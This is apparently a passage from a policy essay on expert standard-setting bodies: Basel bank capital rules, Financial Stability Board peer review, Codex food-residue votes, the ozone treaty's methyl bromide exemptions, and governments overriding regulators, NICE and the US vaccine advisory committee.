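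In 2009 the IASB's trustees agreed to answer to a new Monitoring Board of public authorities, including the European Commission, the SEC and Japan's financial regulator. The board approves the appointment of trustees but has no say over individual standards. The trustees later ruled that the IASB could never again skip public consultation, but could shorten it in an emergency if three-quarters of the trustees agreed. The IASB used the shortened procedure in April 2020, when it gave the public 14 days to comment on a pandemic amendment to its rules on leases. That was a mild test, because few people objected to simpler accounting for shops that had been given a rent holiday. In the United States, a bill to put FASB under a new federal oversight board failed.

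### How 8 per cent became the minimum

The Basel capital ratio arose as much from a trade dispute as from concern about bank safety. After Latin American governments stopped paying their debts in 1982, Congress told American regulators to make banks hold more capital. The banks complained that Japanese rivals with less capital would undercut them. In January 1987 the American and British authorities agreed on a joint standard, and the prospect that they would apply it to foreign banks in New York and London persuaded Japan and the other countries to agree. The Basel Committee published the accord in July 1988. Banks had until the end of 1992 to hold capital equal to 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, at least half of it in core capital such as shareholders' equity.

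The committee published no calculation showing why the figure should be 8 per cent and not 7 or 10. Historians generally describe the figure as a bargain, set at a level that most large international banks could reach by the deadline. The negotiators also bargained over what counted as capital. Japanese banks owned large blocks of shares that had risen in value, and the accord let banks count up to 45 per cent of these unrealised gains. Much of this capital vanished when the Tokyo stock market crashed in 1990.

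The choice of risk weights was just as political. A loan of 100 to a company required capital of 8, a mortgage of 100 required 4, and a loan of 100 to the government of a rich country required nothing. No experiment had shown that mortgages were exactly half as risky as company loans. Basel II, a 2004 revision, let large banks estimate many of the weights with their own models. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, announced a 30 per cent rise in its dividend in July 2007, after the regulator had approved its models and so lowered its capital requirement. Seven weeks later depositors were queuing to withdraw their money.

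The crisis showed that much of what banks counted towards the 8 per cent, such as long-term debt, did not absorb losses while a bank was still operating, and that only shareholders' equity reliably did. Basel III, which the committee agreed in 2010, therefore raised the minimum for equity from an effective 2 per cent to 4.5 per cent and added a buffer of 2.5 per cent, with more for the largest banks. The overall minimum stayed at 8 per cent, or 10.5 per cent with the buffer.

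Economists still disagree widely about how much capital banks should hold. In *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013), Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig argued for equity of 20 to 30 per cent of total assets, with no discount for supposedly safe assets. The answer depends largely on how one weighs the damage from a rare crisis against slightly more expensive loans every year, a kind of judgement Rudner thought no scientist could avoid.

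### The last part of Basel III

The committee did not deal with the banks' models until December 2017, when it agreed on a final package to limit their use. One rule, the output floor, stops a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 per cent of what the standard method would give. If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's model gives 60, the bank must use 72.5. With a minimum capital requirement of 8 per cent, this raises its required capital from 4.8 to 5.8. A related set of rules, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), covers trading risks.

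The package was due to take effect in January 2022. Because of the pandemic, the committee delayed it to 2023 and allowed five more years to phase in the floor (A&O Shearman, *Prudential Regulation In 2026*, 2026). By March 2026, according to the Basel Committee, about three-quarters of its members had put the standards into force or were about to. The United States, home to several of the world's largest banks, was not among them.

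| | Main package | Trading rules |
|---|---|---|
| EU | In force since January 2025 | Temporary relief planned for 2027–29, permanent changes in preparation |
| UK | January 2027 | January 2027, with the rules for banks' own models a year later |
| US | Federal Reserve vote expected in December 2026 | Part of the same vote |

American regulators made their first attempt in 2023, under Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. His plan would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 20 per cent. Banks campaigned against it and persuaded Republicans and dozens of Democrats in Congress to press the Fed to reconsider, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Not all the critics opposed Basel. The plan went well beyond the international text, as Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026) points out, and some of the Fed's own governors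 disliked it.

Barr gave up the supervision post in early 2025, saying that he wanted to avoid a legal battle with President Trump, but stayed on as a governor. His successor, Michelle Bowman, proposed a new version in March 2026 that would cut the largest banks' capital requirements by about 4.8 per cent. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026) gives larger reductions for smaller banks, up to 7.8 per cent for community banks. A large bank that has to hold $100 billion in capital would have needed about $120 billion under Barr's plan and would need about $95 billion under Bowman's. The Fed presented both plans, produced less than three years apart, as implementing the same international agreement. Bowman's had broader support on the Fed's board. Only Barr voted against it, and two other Democratic appointees, including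 Lisa Cook, voted for it while reserving judgement on the final rules.

Asharq Al-Awsat reported in October that most of the bankers it spoke to preferred a quick vote with Democratic support to a further cut in capital requirements that a later administration could reverse. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Fed to adopt the capital rules that month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). A lawsuit accuses her of meeting Wall Street chiefs in secret to shape the rules, and the Fed has asked the court to dismiss it as premature (Perera 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*).

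Other regulators did not want to be stricter than the Americans. If a trade ties up capital of 10 in Paris and 8 in New York, and investors want a 10 per cent return, the Paris bank has to earn 1.0 on the trade and the New York bank only 0.8. The European Commission had already postponed the trading rules by two years, the most that EU law allowed. In June 2026 it adopted a multiplier to offset the rules' effect on banks that would lose from them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*. The multiplier would apply for three years from January 2027 unless the European Parliament or member governments objected. The European Central Bank and the EU's banking regulator agreed to this further delay, officials told Reuters in *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*. Wilkes (2026), in *European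 Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, reported that the Commission was also preparing permanent changes to match the United States. The Commission was still revising them in December.

Britain adopted its main rules in January 2026. Writing for the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the bank supervisor, David Bailey said in *Basel 3.1* that they would not raise overall requirements for the sector. The PRA delayed the rules on banks' own trading models until January 2028 to see what other countries did, and in June it proposed to soften them. One of these rules involves a test that compares a model's predictions with a bank's actual profits and losses. Under the proposal, the PRA would only monitor the results for three years, instead of one, before they could affect a bank's capital. Even this may not match the American terms, judging by the market-risk specialists in *PRA struggles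 to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves* (Wilkes, 2026).

No government has tried to lower the Basel minimum capital ratio of 8 per cent. Governments have instead argued about how to calculate the risk-weighted assets in its denominator, which few voters have heard of. The standard has therefore held better than the delays suggest, though not as well as the unchanged ratio implies. Banks in the main financial centres hold far more equity than in 2007, but nine years after supervisors agreed in 2017 on how to measure risk, they were still changing the rules in response to each other's concessions.

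### The board that checks the others

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is supposed to keep countries to such promises, and some proposals for governing AI would copy its design. Its members include 71 institutions from 25 jurisdictions, mostly finance ministries, central banks and regulators, according to CoinGeek's *FSB annual report warns gaps in 'crypto' regulation*. They agree on recommendations by consensus. Under the FSB's charter, their decisions are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations.

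Its main tool is peer review. Officials from some member countries examine how others have carried out a recommendation, either one country at a time or one subject across many countries, and publish what they find. Members must undergo these reviews, as the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* explains. A review in October 2026 found that fewer than half of jurisdictions had emergency funding for failing banks that was clearly defined, large enough and quick to use, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog urges authorities to close gaps in emergency funding*. Credit Suisse had needed this kind of support three years earlier. The reviewers recommended improvements but could not require them.

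In 2025 the G20 asked for a review of the FSB's record, which Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair who had held the Fed's supervision post, led. The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) gives his interim findings. Countries had almost completed the reforms to derivatives markets, and the largest banks had built up debt that could absorb losses if they failed. But rules for money market funds, insurers and the winding-up of failed banks had large gaps. Quarles saw "a concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years".

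In his final report in October 2026, he blamed mainly national causes, such as differences in law, market structure and political capacity, according to Portfolio.hu's *Figyelmeztetést adtak ki a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026). He also found that the FSB had sometimes made its recommendations needlessly hard to apply by giving too little weight to those differences. For new risks, he advised the FSB to begin with broad principles and add detailed requirements only as it understood the risks better.

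The review was not wholly independent, since the four officials who worked with Quarles all sat on the FSB's governing body. That makes their criticism more believable, if anything, but it may explain why they asked how the FSB could monitor its members better and not whether monitoring is enough. Broad principles are easier for 25 jurisdictions to accept, but a country can also more easily claim to have met them, and a peer reviewer will find it harder to show that it hasn't.

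## Can a technical body settle standards between rival states?

Bank supervisors in rival countries all want fewer bank failures, but governments that export beef and governments that block its import have much less in common. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a United Nations body that sets food standards, has had expert advice on growth-promoting drugs for livestock since the 1980s, and its members still disagree about them. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, also relies on expert panels, and its members have ended most production of the chemicals they set out to eliminate.

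### How Codex judges a drug residue

The UN's food and health agencies set up Codex in 1963. Its members are governments, each with one vote. A separate group, the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), provides the science. The two agencies choose its members as individuals.

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle grow faster and leaner. In a study of human volunteers, the largest dose with no observed effect was 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. JECFA divided this by a safety factor of 50 and rounded down to get an acceptable daily intake of 1 microgram per kilogram, the amount a person could eat every day for life without appreciable risk. For an adult weighing 60 kilograms, that is 60 micrograms a day.

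The committee then assumed that somebody eats a large helping of meat and offal every day, and proposed a maximum residue limit for each tissue:

| Tissue | Eaten per day (g) | Limit (micrograms per kg) | Ractopamine eaten (micrograms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle | 300 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Liver | 100 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Kidney | 50 | 90 | 4.5 |
| Fat | 50 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total | 500 | | 12.0 |

Breakdown products of the drug add to the 12 micrograms, but JECFA judged that the total would stay under 60.

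No experiment shows that 50 is the right safety factor. A more cautious committee that chose 500 would have allowed the same adult only 8 micrograms a day, and the diet in the table would have exceeded that limit. Choosing the factor requires the judgment Rudner described, about how sure is sure enough.

A committee of government officials reviews JECFA's figures, and the full Commission adopts them at the eighth and last step of its procedure. Usually nobody objects, and the drugs that caused trouble are a handful of exceptions. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records that the Commission adopted more than 270 limits for pesticide residues and over 150 rules on food additives at that session.

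### What changed in 1995

For its first three decades the Codex Alimentarius Commission had little power over governments, which could formally accept a standard, accept it with changes or ignore it. In the early 1990s the Commission noted that only about 10 per cent of its members had notified it of acceptances under its procedure for pesticide limits.

The members could still disagree with their scientists. In 1991 they voted against residue limits for four growth hormones that JECFA had judged safe under specified conditions. Resources' *Implications of the Hormone Controversy for International Food Safety Standards* points out that the result suited the European Community, which banned both the hormones and imports of meat from treated animals.

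When the World Trade Organization (WTO) was founded in January 1995, its agreement on food safety and animal and plant health named Codex as the source of international food standards. A country whose rules conform to a Codex standard is presumed to comply with the agreement. A country can set a stricter rule, but must base that rule on a scientific assessment of the risk. If another member successfully challenges the rule and the country keeps it anyway, the challenger may impose tariffs on that country's goods.

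Codex standards remained formally voluntary. A British agriculture minister told Parliament in October 1995 that the Commission's residue limits did not bind its members (Hansard, 1995). But a limit now helped an exporter win a trade case, so exporters and importers both had more reason to fight over it.

### The hormone vote

The Commission voted on hormones again in July 1995, six months after the new trade rules took effect. Bevilaqua records in *The Codex Alimentarius Commission and its Influence* that this time it approved standards for five of them, by 33 votes to 29 in a secret ballot. JECFA had found that three natural hormones left residues too small to need a numerical limit, and it had proposed limits for two synthetic ones.

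The Europeans had several objections. Their consumers distrusted hormones in meat, partly because of a scandal over contaminated baby food in Italy around 1980. Officials doubted that farmers would always use the hormones as directed, and Europe already had more beef than it could sell. JECFA's finding was relevant only to the first two objections, and it assumed that farmers would follow the directions.

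The United States and Canada took the ban to the WTO in 1996. The WTO's appeal judges ruled in 1998 that the EU was free to choose a higher level of protection than Codex, but that it had not based this ban on a proper risk assessment. The EU kept the ban, and from 1999 the United States put 100 per cent tariffs on about $117 million a year of European goods, while Canada imposed smaller ones. The EU commissioned new studies, and the legal dispute continued until 2009, when the EU agreed to admit a duty-free quota of high-quality beef from untreated cattle. The United States then began to lift its tariffs. The dispute eased because the EU had offered market access as compensation for the ban, although neither side had changed its mind about hormones.

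### Sixty-nine to sixty-seven

The dispute over ractopamine followed the same course. By 2011 the proposed limits had reached the last step, and members voted 68 to 59 against holding a vote on them. The US trade office (USTR) and the agriculture department jointly complained that political considerations should not cloud the decisions of a food safety authority.

A year later Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for a secret ballot. According to USDA, members voted 92 to 41 to hold a secret ballot, 68 to 64 to proceed to a decision, and 69 to 67 to adopt the ractopamine limits. Seven members abstained from the last vote, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. If one delegate had changed sides, that vote would have been a tie. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* called the adoption a big win for the trade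 interests of the United States, Brazil and Canada.

The two sides disagreed about whether their dispute was scientific. USDA held that JECFA had resolved the scientific issues, apart from a limit for lung tissue, and that opponents were mainly raising consumer concerns. The EU replied, in the European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012), that its own food safety authority had found too little data to set any limit. The authority had objected that the human study included only six healthy men, one of whom had to leave because of effects on his heart. China objected that JECFA's standard diet leaves out pig's lung, which many Chinese people eat.

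These were fair criticisms of the evidence, but better evidence would probably not have changed the EU's vote. At the same session the EU opposed putting zilpaterol, a similar drug, on the list for JECFA to assess. According to USDA, the EU argued that it would block adoption anyway, so an assessment would waste time and money. The food agency's lawyer advised that drugs meeting the criteria had always gone on the list. The Commission added zilpaterol and adopted limits for it in 2023, again by a vote.

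Most of the losing side in the vote did not adopt the Codex limit. The EU and China kept their bans on ractopamine, and within months Russia began to require proof that imported meat was free of it. Taiwan, which is not a Codex member, allowed the drug in beef soon afterwards, at the Codex limit. Alemanno and Capodieci, in *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*, expected another endless transatlantic trade dispute, but no exporter seems to have taken the European ban to the WTO. Large American pork companies instead stopped using ractopamine so that they could sell to China. Some of the world's biggest exporters now follow the importers' rule rather than the Codex limit.

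The EU's governments accepted the experts' role more readily than the vote. The Council of the EU (2012) regretted that Codex had adopted a standard by a margin of two votes when consensus was one of its fundamental principles. The United States, which had won the vote, also thought that votes should be a rare exception. At the same session, the EU and the United States presented a joint paper asking for more money for the scientific committees. Codex has kept its experts and their method through thirty years of this dispute, but it can't make a large importer follow the result. It has sometimes avoided the problem by not deciding. USDA notes that limits for a hormone that raises milk yields in cows had been held at the last step since 1995.

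### How the ozone treaty uses its experts

The chief American negotiator of the treaty to control chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) told the Senate that few gamblers would have bet on success when talks began (Benedick, 2005). CFCs were cheap, non-flammable and in nearly every refrigerator. Two chemists had warned in 1974 that they would damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light, but the size of the effect was uncertain. In 1987 governments agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century, and every UN member state has since joined the treaty.

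Three panels advise the treaty's member governments. One assesses the state of the ozone layer, another the effects of its loss on health and the environment, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) assesses what could replace each chemical and at what cost. The treaty requires governments to review its controls at least every four years in light of such assessments. The panels don't set phase-out dates, decide who pays or punish anyone. TEAP (2026), for example, estimates that recycled halon 1301, a gas used to fight fires on aircraft and elsewhere, will run out around 2035, give or take four years, but it only suggests that governments consider whether to change the procedure for requesting new supplies.

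Governments can act on such advice quickly because the treaty distinguishes between an amendment and an adjustment. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Speeding up the phase-out of a listed chemical requires only an adjustment, which binds every member six months after formal notice, without ratification. If governments cannot reach consensus on an adjustment, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. In practice they have always reached consensus. They used adjustments to turn the 50 per cent cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and then brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries. Developing countries had more time, and a fund financed by the rich countries paid their extra costs.

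### Methyl bromide

Farmers pump methyl bromide into soil to kill worms, fungi and weeds before they plant strawberries or tomatoes. Rich countries agreed to stop by January 2005, except for "critical" uses. EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* lists two conditions for a critical use: losing it would cause a significant market disruption, and the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. A government has to nominate each use, a committee under the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) recommends an amount, and the governments decide together.

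The committee's work is mostly arithmetic based on disputed assumptions. Suppose a government requests 30 tonnes to treat 100 hectares at 300 kilograms per hectare. If the committee finds that an alternative would work on 40 hectares, and that plastic sheeting would let growers use 200 kilograms per hectare on the other 60, it recommends 12 tonnes. Changing the standard dose or the meaning of "economically feasible", a phrase governments had not defined, therefore changes every recommendation.

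By early 2004 the members had failed to agree on the first exemptions and called a special meeting in Montreal. According to UNEP's *Report of the First Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2004), governments had initially requested 15,838 tonnes for 2005, and the experts had recommended 13,158. The uses approved at the meeting add up to about 13,400 tonnes, partly because the governments granted Spain an additional quantity there. The United States received about 8,900 tonnes, less than the 9,446 it wanted. It could produce or import only 7,659 tonnes and had to take the rest from stocks.

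The American delegation also wanted exemptions for three years at a time. TEAP had warned that this might discourage growers from looking for alternatives, and the meeting kept to one year. Developing countries complained that their farmers were giving up the chemical early and would have to compete with farmers in rich countries who were still using it. They had a point, since EPA's figures show that the United States eventually got permission to use 37 per cent of its baseline (its 1991 consumption) in the year when use was supposed to end. The year before, the ordinary limit on new supplies had been 30 per cent.

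In one exchange, the procedure restrained the experts as well as the governments. A representative of California's strawberry growers said the recommended figure for their crop was too low and asked for 1,542 tonnes. Jonathan Banks, the committee's co-chair, agreed from the floor. The European Community's delegate objected that other growers had not had the chance to make their case, and that a panel with a set procedure should follow it. Banks then said he had not meant to endorse the number, and the request went back to the committee's next meeting.

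The United States and eight other countries put on record that only governments could change the standards for judging requests, because TEAP had announced that it intended to change one. The meeting also ordered a review of the committee's membership, working methods and conflict-of-interest forms. This could have been the start of an attack on the experts, but the committee kept its job, and requests fell steadily. The totals below, in tonnes, come from TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) and include requests that arrived after the special meeting:

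| Year of use | Requested | Granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,700 | 16,050 | 86% |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 84% |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 80% |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 100% |
| 2015 | 917 | 745 | 81% |
| 2020 | 111 | 83 | 75% |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 100% |

The rise in 2015 came when the deadline for developing countries arrived and some of them also asked for exemptions. The last use on the list was for strawberry plants on Prince Edward Island in Canada. Canada's regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil in June 2025, according to *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025). TEAP received no requests in 2026.

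Governments stayed close to the experts' figures in 2004, but this is weaker evidence of deference than it looks, because the experts had recommended 83 per cent of what governments asked for. The experts also depended on the applicants for information. In 47 cases, covering 10,514 tonnes, they at first could not tell why an alternative would not work and only noted the government's claim. When told to decide, they recommended all or part of the requested amount in 44 of those cases.

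The treaty also has a much larger exemption that never went through this process. It allows unlimited use of methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, such as killing insects in timber and grain before export. TEAP puts this use at about 8,000 tonnes in 2024. It considers several alternatives at least as effective as methyl bromide for pre-shipment treatment and has suggested that governments narrow the exemption.

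### Shared knowledge or shared interests?

The political scientist Peter Haas offered the best-known account of how experts bring governments together. His *Introduction* (Haas, 1992) defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, tests for judging evidence, and a policy aim. When governments face a problem they don't understand, they turn to these experts, who explain it and may help them work out their own interests. If the experts then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can last.

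Haas applied this to ozone in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992). Atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered the evidence, took it to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. He credits the community with affecting both the timing and strictness of the controls.

The rival explanation gives more weight to the companies. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that the firms that controlled the technology were central because the problem could be solved mainly by technological means. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, earned only about 2 per cent of its revenue from them. Once a treaty had removed CFCs from the market, it could hope to sell more expensive substitutes that few competitors could make. Falkner accepts that regulation also pushed firms to innovate.

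DuPont's conduct gives some support to each side. In early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify a drastic cut in CFCs. Later that month a NASA-led panel reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its commercial position had not changed in those weeks, so the scientists' report evidently mattered. But DuPont would have found the report much harder to accept without the prospect of a substitute.

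Participants wrote much of the literature on the Protocol, and people who spent years on a panel may overrate what it achieved. Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*, describe their contributors as people intimately involved in protecting the ozone layer.

Methyl bromide is a better test because the same treaty covered it and TEAP advised on it too, but the economics differed. No single substitute worked on every crop and soil, and growers would bear the cost without gaining a new product to sell. If shared knowledge were enough, methyl bromide should have been phased out about as quickly as CFCs. Instead, it took another twenty years after the deadline, which favours Falkner's explanation.

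The quarantine exemption, however, suggests that the yearly review made a difference and that substitutes do not spread on merit alone. Growers had to justify their use of methyl bromide every year to a committee that knew the alternatives, and their consumption fell almost to nothing. Quarantine and pre-shipment users never had to do this, and they still consume thousands of tonnes, some of it where TEAP thinks other treatments would work. The comparison is imperfect because importing countries often insist on methyl bromide.

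Interests also explain more of the Codex story. Haas's theory applies to governments that are unsure what they want. By 1995 the Europeans had banned hormones for seven years, and the Americans knew how much beef they hoped to sell. JECFA could advise both sides on the risk from residues, but it had nothing to offer a European government that would anger its voters and farmers by accepting the meat. The ozone treaty, by contrast, offered manufacturers a market for substitutes, developing countries money, and strawberry growers extra time. Its experts were useful largely because they could work out how much of each was needed.

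## What happens when a government overrides or replaces its experts?

A government that dislikes its experts' decisions can pass a law to reduce their powers. It can also appoint different experts, cut their budget or ignore them, usually without changing the law. Political scientists who count losses of formal powers find few lasting ones. But such a count would miss the American government's replacement of every member of its vaccine committee in 2025, because the committee kept the same powers.

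### How often attacks end in a loss of powers

*Reversing delegation?* (Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni, 2022) collects studies of bodies that seemed especially likely to lose powers because politicians had attacked them fiercely: human rights courts, the WTO, the Basel Committee, the European Central Bank, Latin American central banks and European regulators. It counts criticism as an attack only if officials with power over the body publicly challenged its legitimacy over a sustained period. It counts both a loss of powers and tighter political control as de-delegation, but only if the formal rules changed.

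Most of the bodies lost little power, and several gained powers. International bodies came under the strongest attack but rarely lost powers, because their member governments would have had to agree to the change. National agencies lost powers more often. Thatcher and colleagues describe most of the changes to Latin American central banks as small, although these changes mainly required the banks to finance government deficits. Such a requirement may take only a few lines of law and still make low inflation much harder to achieve.

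Rangoni and Thatcher (2022), in *National De-delegation in Multi-Level Settings*, studied telecoms and electricity regulators in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain from 2000 to 2020. They list 14 attempts to weaken the regulators. Governments abandoned three, made four temporary and reversed the other seven.

The list makes the regulators look safer than they were because it contains only attempts that failed or came to an end. The same study's chronologies record other losses of power with no reversal. Spain's energy regulator, for example, lost powers over inspections, disputes and mergers in the early 2010s. Some reversals were also slow. Spain took about twenty years to give its regulator back the power to set network tariffs, which make up about 40 per cent of the final price of electricity.

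Governments took powers from regulators both where prices rose and where they fell. Household electricity prices rose by an average of 33 per cent after 2008, and several governments took back control of them. Telecoms prices fell over the same period, but governments still weakened telecoms regulators when competition threatened a favoured national company. Germany, for example, took a decision away from its regulator by exempting Deutsche Telekom, in which the state owned a large stake, from having to open its new network to rivals.

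### Protection from outside

The European Union was the regulators' most effective protector. EU law increasingly required member states to have independent regulators with certain powers, and the European Commission could take a government to court for breaking it. In the early 2010s, Italy's government passed a law to separate Telecom Italia's network from some of its services, a decision that belonged to the regulator. The government amended the law within weeks, after the Commission opened legal proceedings.

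European networks of regulators also published statements supporting their members, but these statements mattered less. One official told Rangoni and Thatcher that governments worried more about the Commission's legal proceedings than about letters from the telecoms network. In Germany, the energy regulator did not resist losing its power over tariffs, but the Commission sued anyway and won in 2021.

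US federal advisory committees and, since Brexit, British agencies have no European Commission above them, so they have to rely on courts and allies at home.

Politicians can also disable a body without changing its formal powers, which Thatcher and colleagues call "de facto de-delegation". The United States refused to approve new judges for the WTO's Appellate Body, which by the end of 2019 had too few members to hear new cases, though its powers had not changed. European governments that did not comply with Basel standards similarly left the Basel Committee intact. Expert bodies may rarely lose their formal powers because politicians often have easier ways to get what they want.

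### Unpopular decisions and the opposition they create

An expert body may also provoke opposition by doing what made it useful. Onoda (2023), in *Rationing drugs in England and France*, argues that delegation allows experts to make decisions that politicians would avoid, and that the people who lose from those decisions then organise against the experts. Such opposition is most likely when the losers are easy to identify and the public can see how they were affected.

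England set up the National Institute for Clinical Excellence, now the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), in 1999 to judge whether drugs were worth their cost to the National Health Service (NHS). Ministers had little power to overturn its guidance on a drug. Between 2000 and 2015 NICE refused or restricted 232 of the 571 treatments it appraised, about 40 per cent.

Drug companies had little success lobbying ministers through business forums, but they did better when newspapers featured cancer patients. In 2008 the press reported the death of a woman with bowel cancer who had lost her NHS treatment because she had paid privately for a drug. The health secretary ordered a review, and NICE then agreed to accept higher costs for some drugs that prolonged the lives of dying patients. A parliamentary committee objected that the NHS would get less health for its money.

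Before the 2010 election the Conservative leader, David Cameron, promised a separate fund for cancer drugs that NICE had rejected. By March 2015 the Cancer Drugs Fund had spent £968 million from the NHS budget. The fund overrode many of NICE's decisions without changing its powers. In 2016 the government gave NICE a central role in running the fund, which now mostly pays for promising drugs while researchers collect more evidence.

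In France, experts advised on which drugs health insurance should cover, and the health minister decided. A review begun in 1999 found that 835 of the 4,490 covered drugs had too little medical benefit. Ministers mostly reduced these drugs' prices or the share that insurance paid instead of removing them from the list. In 2006 the experts recommended removing another 145, but the minister, Xavier Bertrand, declined, saying his job was to consider "social reality" as well as science.

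French policy was more stable, as Onoda says, but largely because ministers avoided difficult decisions. One of the drugs French experts had judged insufficient was Mediator, a diabetes medicine alleged to have killed between 500 and 2,000 people before its withdrawal in 2009. NICE, meanwhile, lost some disputes over cancer drugs but continued to refuse other drugs. A comparison of two countries cannot establish a general rule, and Onoda is cautious about extending it. But it does show that stability alone is a poor measure of success, because an expert body will attract little opposition if ministers reject its advice whenever following it would be politically difficult.

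### New members for the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, since 1964. The CDC's director decides whether to adopt the committee's recommendations. Once the CDC adopts a recommendation, most private insurers have to cover the vaccine without charging patients. The committee also decides which vaccines a federal programme buys for about half of American children. In many states, its recommendations determine which vaccines a pharmacist can give without a prescription.

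In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longstanding critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the federal government's vaccine advisory committee. Unlike Federal Reserve governors, they had no legal protection against removal without cause. Kennedy said that conflicts of interest had made the committee a rubber stamp for vaccines and that removing every member was necessary to restore public confidence. His department added that the previous administration had appointed all of them, so without the dismissals President Trump could not have chosen a majority until 2028.

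An elected government can reasonably want some say over who advises it, although members serve staggered terms so that no single government chooses all of them. The evidence for the charge about conflicts of interest was weaker. Researchers at the University of Southern California found that the share of members reporting conflicts fell from about 43 per cent in 2000 to 5 per cent in 2024. Members with a conflict also had to abstain from the votes it affected. Some of Kennedy's appointees had been paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against vaccine manufacturers.

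Kennedy named eight replacements within two days, one of whom withdrew, and added more later. Their main votes in 2025 were:

| Month | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| June | Use only flu vaccines without thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury | 5–1, one abstention |
| September | Give children under four separate chickenpox and measles, mumps and rubella vaccines, not a combined one | 8–3, one abstention |
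| September | Leave COVID-19 vaccination to individual decision | 12–0 |
| December | Stop recommending a hepatitis B dose at birth for every baby whose mother tests negative | 8–3 |

The new members split 6–6 on a proposal to require a prescription for COVID-19 vaccines, so it failed. They were less practised than their predecessors. In September they voted to let the federal programme keep paying for the combined vaccine for children under four, then reversed the decision the next morning.

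The way the committee gathered evidence also changed. For decades, doctors' societies had helped its working groups review studies before a vote, but in the summer of 2025 the government excluded them, saying they were interest groups with their own biases. At the December meeting, a lawyer known for suing over vaccines gave a long presentation on the childhood schedule.

The CDC's director, Susan Monarez, lost her job in August after less than a month. She told the Senate that Kennedy had demanded she approve the committee's recommendations before seeing them. Kennedy denied this. If her account is right, he wanted to control both the advice and the official who was supposed to check it.

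The CDC had recommended vaccinating every child against 17 diseases. In January 2026 it cut that number to 11. President Trump had asked for a comparison with other rich countries, and officials pointed to Denmark's shorter list. Kennedy had already replaced the committee's members, but he made this much larger change without a vote from them.

### The lawsuit

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025 over an earlier change to COVID-19 recommendations, and later challenged the new appointments and the January schedule. On 16 March 2026, Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, suspended the schedule, the appointments of 13 members and the votes they had taken while the case continued.

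The main law on the committee's membership was the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires such bodies to be fairly balanced and protects them from inappropriate influence. Murphy found that most of the members appeared to have no meaningful experience with vaccines, and that the government had probably broken the law by bypassing the committee in January. He had to decide only whether the government had followed the proper procedure, not whether a baby needs a hepatitis B vaccine at birth.

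The order was provisional and did not reinstate the dismissed members. The committee called off a meeting planned for that week. Suspending the new committee's work could not ensure that doctors would trust the next one.

### States and doctors choose other advisers

By then, many doctors and state governments had stopped waiting for the federal committee. The American Academy of Pediatrics had published a joint childhood schedule with the CDC's advisers since 1995. In August 2025 it departed from federal policy by recommending COVID-19 vaccination for all children aged six months to two years, and in January 2026 it published a separate schedule that kept most of the vaccines the CDC had dropped. Obstetricians and infectious disease specialists also issued their own advice. The Vaccine Integrity Project at the University of Minnesota reviewed evidence for them.

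California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance in September 2025 to issue joint vaccine recommendations, and several north-eastern states set up a similar group. By early 2026, more than twenty states had said they would not follow some or all of the new federal childhood vaccine schedule. Florida, by contrast, announced that it wanted to end every vaccine requirement for schoolchildren.

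Replacing the federal committee's advisers also led to changes in state law. In September 2025 CVS, a large pharmacy chain, was asking for prescriptions for COVID-19 vaccines in more than a dozen states, partly because pharmacists' powers there depended on the committee's recommendations. California then passed a law that preserved the recommendations as of 1 January 2025 and allowed its own health department to update them. Other states let their officials rely on medical societies. The main association of health insurers promised that its members would keep covering vaccines recommended before September 2025, but only until the end of 2026.

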